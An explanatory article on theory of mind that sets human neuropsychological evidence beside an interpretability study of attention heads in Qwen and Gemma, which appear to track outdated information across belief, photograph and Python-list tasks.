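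Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence because it can show what a task requires. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) used a version of the photograph task that answers Perner's objection. A woman photographs two open boxes, one of which contains an object. A man swaps the closed boxes and then shows the photograph as a clue to where the object is now. The photograph is therefore misleading about the present, like a false belief.

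Of 11 patients, seven failed both the belief task and the photograph task, and four passed both. Three of those who failed had damage near the left temporoparietal junction, yet did well on control trials with similar demands on memory and self-control. They may have trouble with misleading representations in general, or people may use their ability to reason about beliefs for photographs too.

Children with autism show the opposite pattern, often failing false-belief tasks but passing photograph tasks. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, called studies of autism the clearest evidence so far for an ability specific to minds. Apperly and colleagues describe a later experiment that weakens this evidence. When the photographed scene was empty and the object appeared only afterwards, children with autism did no better on the photograph task than on the false-belief task. The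 evidence that humans have a specialised mechanism for reasoning about minds is therefore substantial but unsettled.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues wrote matching prompts for three tasks. In each, something stores information about the world, the world changes, and the question is about the stored information.

| Task | Stored information is out of date | Stored information is current | Question |
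|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move it | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it | The photographer takes the picture afterwards | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Code | List b is a copy of list a, and then one item in a changes | List b is only another name for list a, and then one item in a changes | What is that item in b? |

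The code task uses a basic feature of the programming language Python and involves no person, picture or story. `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list, so a later change to `a` doesn't affect `b`, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so the change appears in both.

The researchers then patched each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads in turn, at the last token of the prompt. They scored each head by how far this moved the model towards the answer they predicted:

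score = (logit of predicted answer − logit of correct answer, after patching) − (the same difference before patching)

Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 12 and the predicted answer has a logit of 8. The difference, predicted minus correct, is −4. If patching one head changes the logits to 11 and 10, the difference rises by 3, to −1, so the head's score is 3.

The two prompts in each pair have the same answer, but only one involves out-of-date information. In one belief story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice's knowledge, so she would go to Elm Avenue. In its partner, she watches the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she would go to Elm Avenue again. Copying a head's output from the first story into the second should make no difference if the head carries only the answer. If the head signals that her information is out of date, copying its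 output should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer to both stories.

In other pairs, Alice's information is equally up to date in both stories but the answers differ. In a third set, the stories differ in both the answer and how up to date Alice's information is.

### Two groups of heads

The heads that signalled outdated information in the belief stories were mainly in layers 29 to 35. Those that affected which answer the model retrieved were mainly in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21, so these are mostly different heads.

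Their effects were also roughly additive. When both things changed, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores from the two separate experiments, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. The correlation was 0.81 for the outdated-information scores alone and 0.72 for the retrieval scores alone. In Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, the correlation for the sum was 0.99.

This supports a two-step process in which the model registers that the stored information is out of date and then looks up the matching answer. The addition is only approximate, since the best fit in Qwen multiplies the retrieval scores by about four-fifths. The scores also come from patching one head at a time, so they don't show how the heads behave when several change together.

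The retrieval heads are not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues found a very similar pattern of scores when the story had no observer and the question asked where the truck was.

### Moving the signal from one task to another

For outdated information, the belief scores correlated at 0.87 with the code scores and 0.76 with the photograph scores. The same heads could still carry a different signal in each task, so Sahin and colleagues tested whether a signal taken from one task works in another.

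They chose 22 heads that matter for outdated information in belief stories, excluding those most important for retrieval. For each head, they averaged the difference between its outputs on outdated and current prompts in one task. They then added this direction to the head's output in a second task, at the strength normal for the second task, and measured how far the model moved towards the alternative answer.

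On belief questions, the direction from belief prompts shifted the answer by 20.9 logits compared with random directions of the same size. The direction from photographs shifted it by 23.2 logits and the one from code by 15.6. A shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by more than a billion. Shuffling the directions among the 22 heads shifted the answer by less than one logit, so disturbing these heads isn't enough to produce the larger shifts.

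The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

| Questions | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

In the top row, the photograph direction did slightly better on belief questions than the belief direction, even though the belief direction had the advantage that Sahin and colleagues calculated and tested it on the same prompts. If these heads carried a signal that was special to beliefs, the photograph direction should have lacked it.

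The other rows show weaker transfer. If all three tasks used a single signal, the direction found for one task should work about equally well on the others, but the code direction had less than a quarter of the normal effect on photographs. The tasks probably share only part of the signal. The test may also have missed heads that matter more for the other two tasks, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on belief stories.

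### Outdated, or just mentioned first?

In all the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is also the first place mentioned. The signal could therefore mean "give the first place", regardless of whether it is out of date.

Sahin and colleagues tested this with code, where they could move the relevant item around. They compared the heads' outputs across 144 short programs. Outputs were similar mainly when b was a copy in both programs or in neither, with a correlation of 0.85. Position mattered much less. Patching the heads also had about the same effect when the right answer was at the same position in both programs.

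In a more complicated set of programs, each with a copy of a list and a second name for the original, position mattered more than whether the question was about the copy. The simple position rule therefore doesn't explain the results for code on its own, but it may contribute to them. Nobody has separated the two effects in the stories. Researchers could do so by writing some stories in which the outdated place comes second.

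In the complicated programs, the heads distinguished the copy from the original list even when the question was about an item that hadn't changed. Their signal therefore seems to mark that the lists as a whole have diverged, rather than whether the particular item differs. If the heads work the same way for Alice, they may signal that her information is out of date even when the question is about something she is still right about.

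### From the signal to the answer

Redirecting the attention of 26 later heads from one location to the other often left the model's answer unchanged. Adding the outdated-information direction to true-belief stories made Qwen give the outdated location 31.1% of the time, while removing it from false-belief stories made Qwen give the current location only 5.3% of the time.

Adding the direction lowered accuracy on true-belief stories from 92.9% to 64.4%. Adding a direction calculated after shuffling the "true" and "false" labels also lowered it, to 78.2%, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model.

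To measure how much of the effect passes through the heads' attention, the researchers kept the added direction but restored the 26 heads' original queries, which help determine where they attend. This undid 58% of the shift in logits on true-belief stories and 21% on false-belief stories. Restoring the queries of other heads in the same layers undid 5% to 7%. The signal therefore affects the answer partly by guiding where the model attends, but it must also act by other routes.

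### Three explanations

The code results count strongly against the idea that Qwen passes false-belief tests by having memorised how such stories go, because heads that had learned only the conventions of these stories shouldn't respond to Python lists. A more abstract pattern, such as "one thing keeps the old value and another gets the new one", could still explain the results. Sahin and colleagues can't rule this out, because they used only three story templates and one code template, all simple. But a pattern that covers Alice, a photograph and a list is already close to a general method.

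The transfer results are also hard to reconcile with a mechanism specific to minds, at least in the heads that were patched. But those heads were patched only at the last token, after the model had read the whole story, so it may already have worked out whether Alice saw the truck move. In the lookback account of LLaMA, the model starts processing who can see whom at earlier tokens.

The tasks differ most in that earlier step. To know whether Alice's information is current, a reader has to understand that people learn from what they see or hear. For the photograph, the reader needs to know when it was taken, and for the list, what `copy()` does. A model could have a part that only works out whether a person's information is current and passes the result to the general heads, and patching at the last token would miss that part.

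Sahin and colleagues also looked only at attention heads. Han and colleagues found neurons that matter more for social tasks than for other kinds of reasoning, and these are in the feed-forward parts of their models. The two findings are compatible, since a model could use specialised neurons to understand a social situation and general heads to retrieve the answer.

The third explanation, a general mechanism for outdated information, fits the results best. It also fits the removal experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues, in which models got worse at both tracking objects and answering questions about minds. However, the evidence covers two models, and the tests of transfer and attention covered only Qwen. Sahin and colleagues didn't test desires, intentions, nested beliefs or characters who change their minds several times. They expect the same pattern only in tasks that involve a difference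 between two states of affairs.

These results don't yet show that Qwen works differently from people. Brain scans measure how strongly a region responds, while patching measures how much a head affects the answer. A region could respond more to beliefs and still be needed for photographs. The brain-injured patients, who passed or failed both tasks together, are the closer comparison.

### Is a general mechanism a lesser skill?

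Long before language models existed, Zaitchik gave a good reason to think so. She imagined a child who thinks of the mind as a bucket that collects copies of events. This child could pass the false-belief task only by remembering who was where when each thing happened. But the child couldn't understand how two people who saw the same event could believe different things about it, because that requires knowing that people interpret what they see.

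A mechanism that only registers outdated information would have the same limits. It wouldn't explain why someone misreads a friend's message or believes a flattering lie. It also wouldn't indicate what Alice wants, which a model needs to know to predict whether she will look for tacos at all. On the stricter view that theory of mind requires a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, such a mechanism is at most one component of theory of mind.

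People's understanding of beliefs may also rest on something general. When Zaitchik found that children struggle with photographs as much as with beliefs, many psychologists concluded that children come to understand beliefs by learning what representations are. They still accepted that children have this ability. Similarly, someone who can split a restaurant bill has that ability even though the arithmetic they use isn't specific to restaurants.

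A general mechanism may be more reliable than a specialized one. A model that had learned only about marbles and baskets would probably fail on an unfamiliar story, whereas one that detects when any stored information is out of date would have a better chance. If theory of mind is an ability rather than a particular method, the mechanism should be judged by how many cases it covers, whether or not it also works on photographs.

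The popcorn story would be a useful test of that. In all the stories that Sahin and colleagues used, something moves or changes. In the popcorn story, a false label leads Sam to believe that the bag contains chocolate, so her belief was never true and can't be out of date. If the same heads also respond when Sam is mistaken, they respond to more than outdated information. If they don't, Qwen must use something else for unexpected-contents stories.
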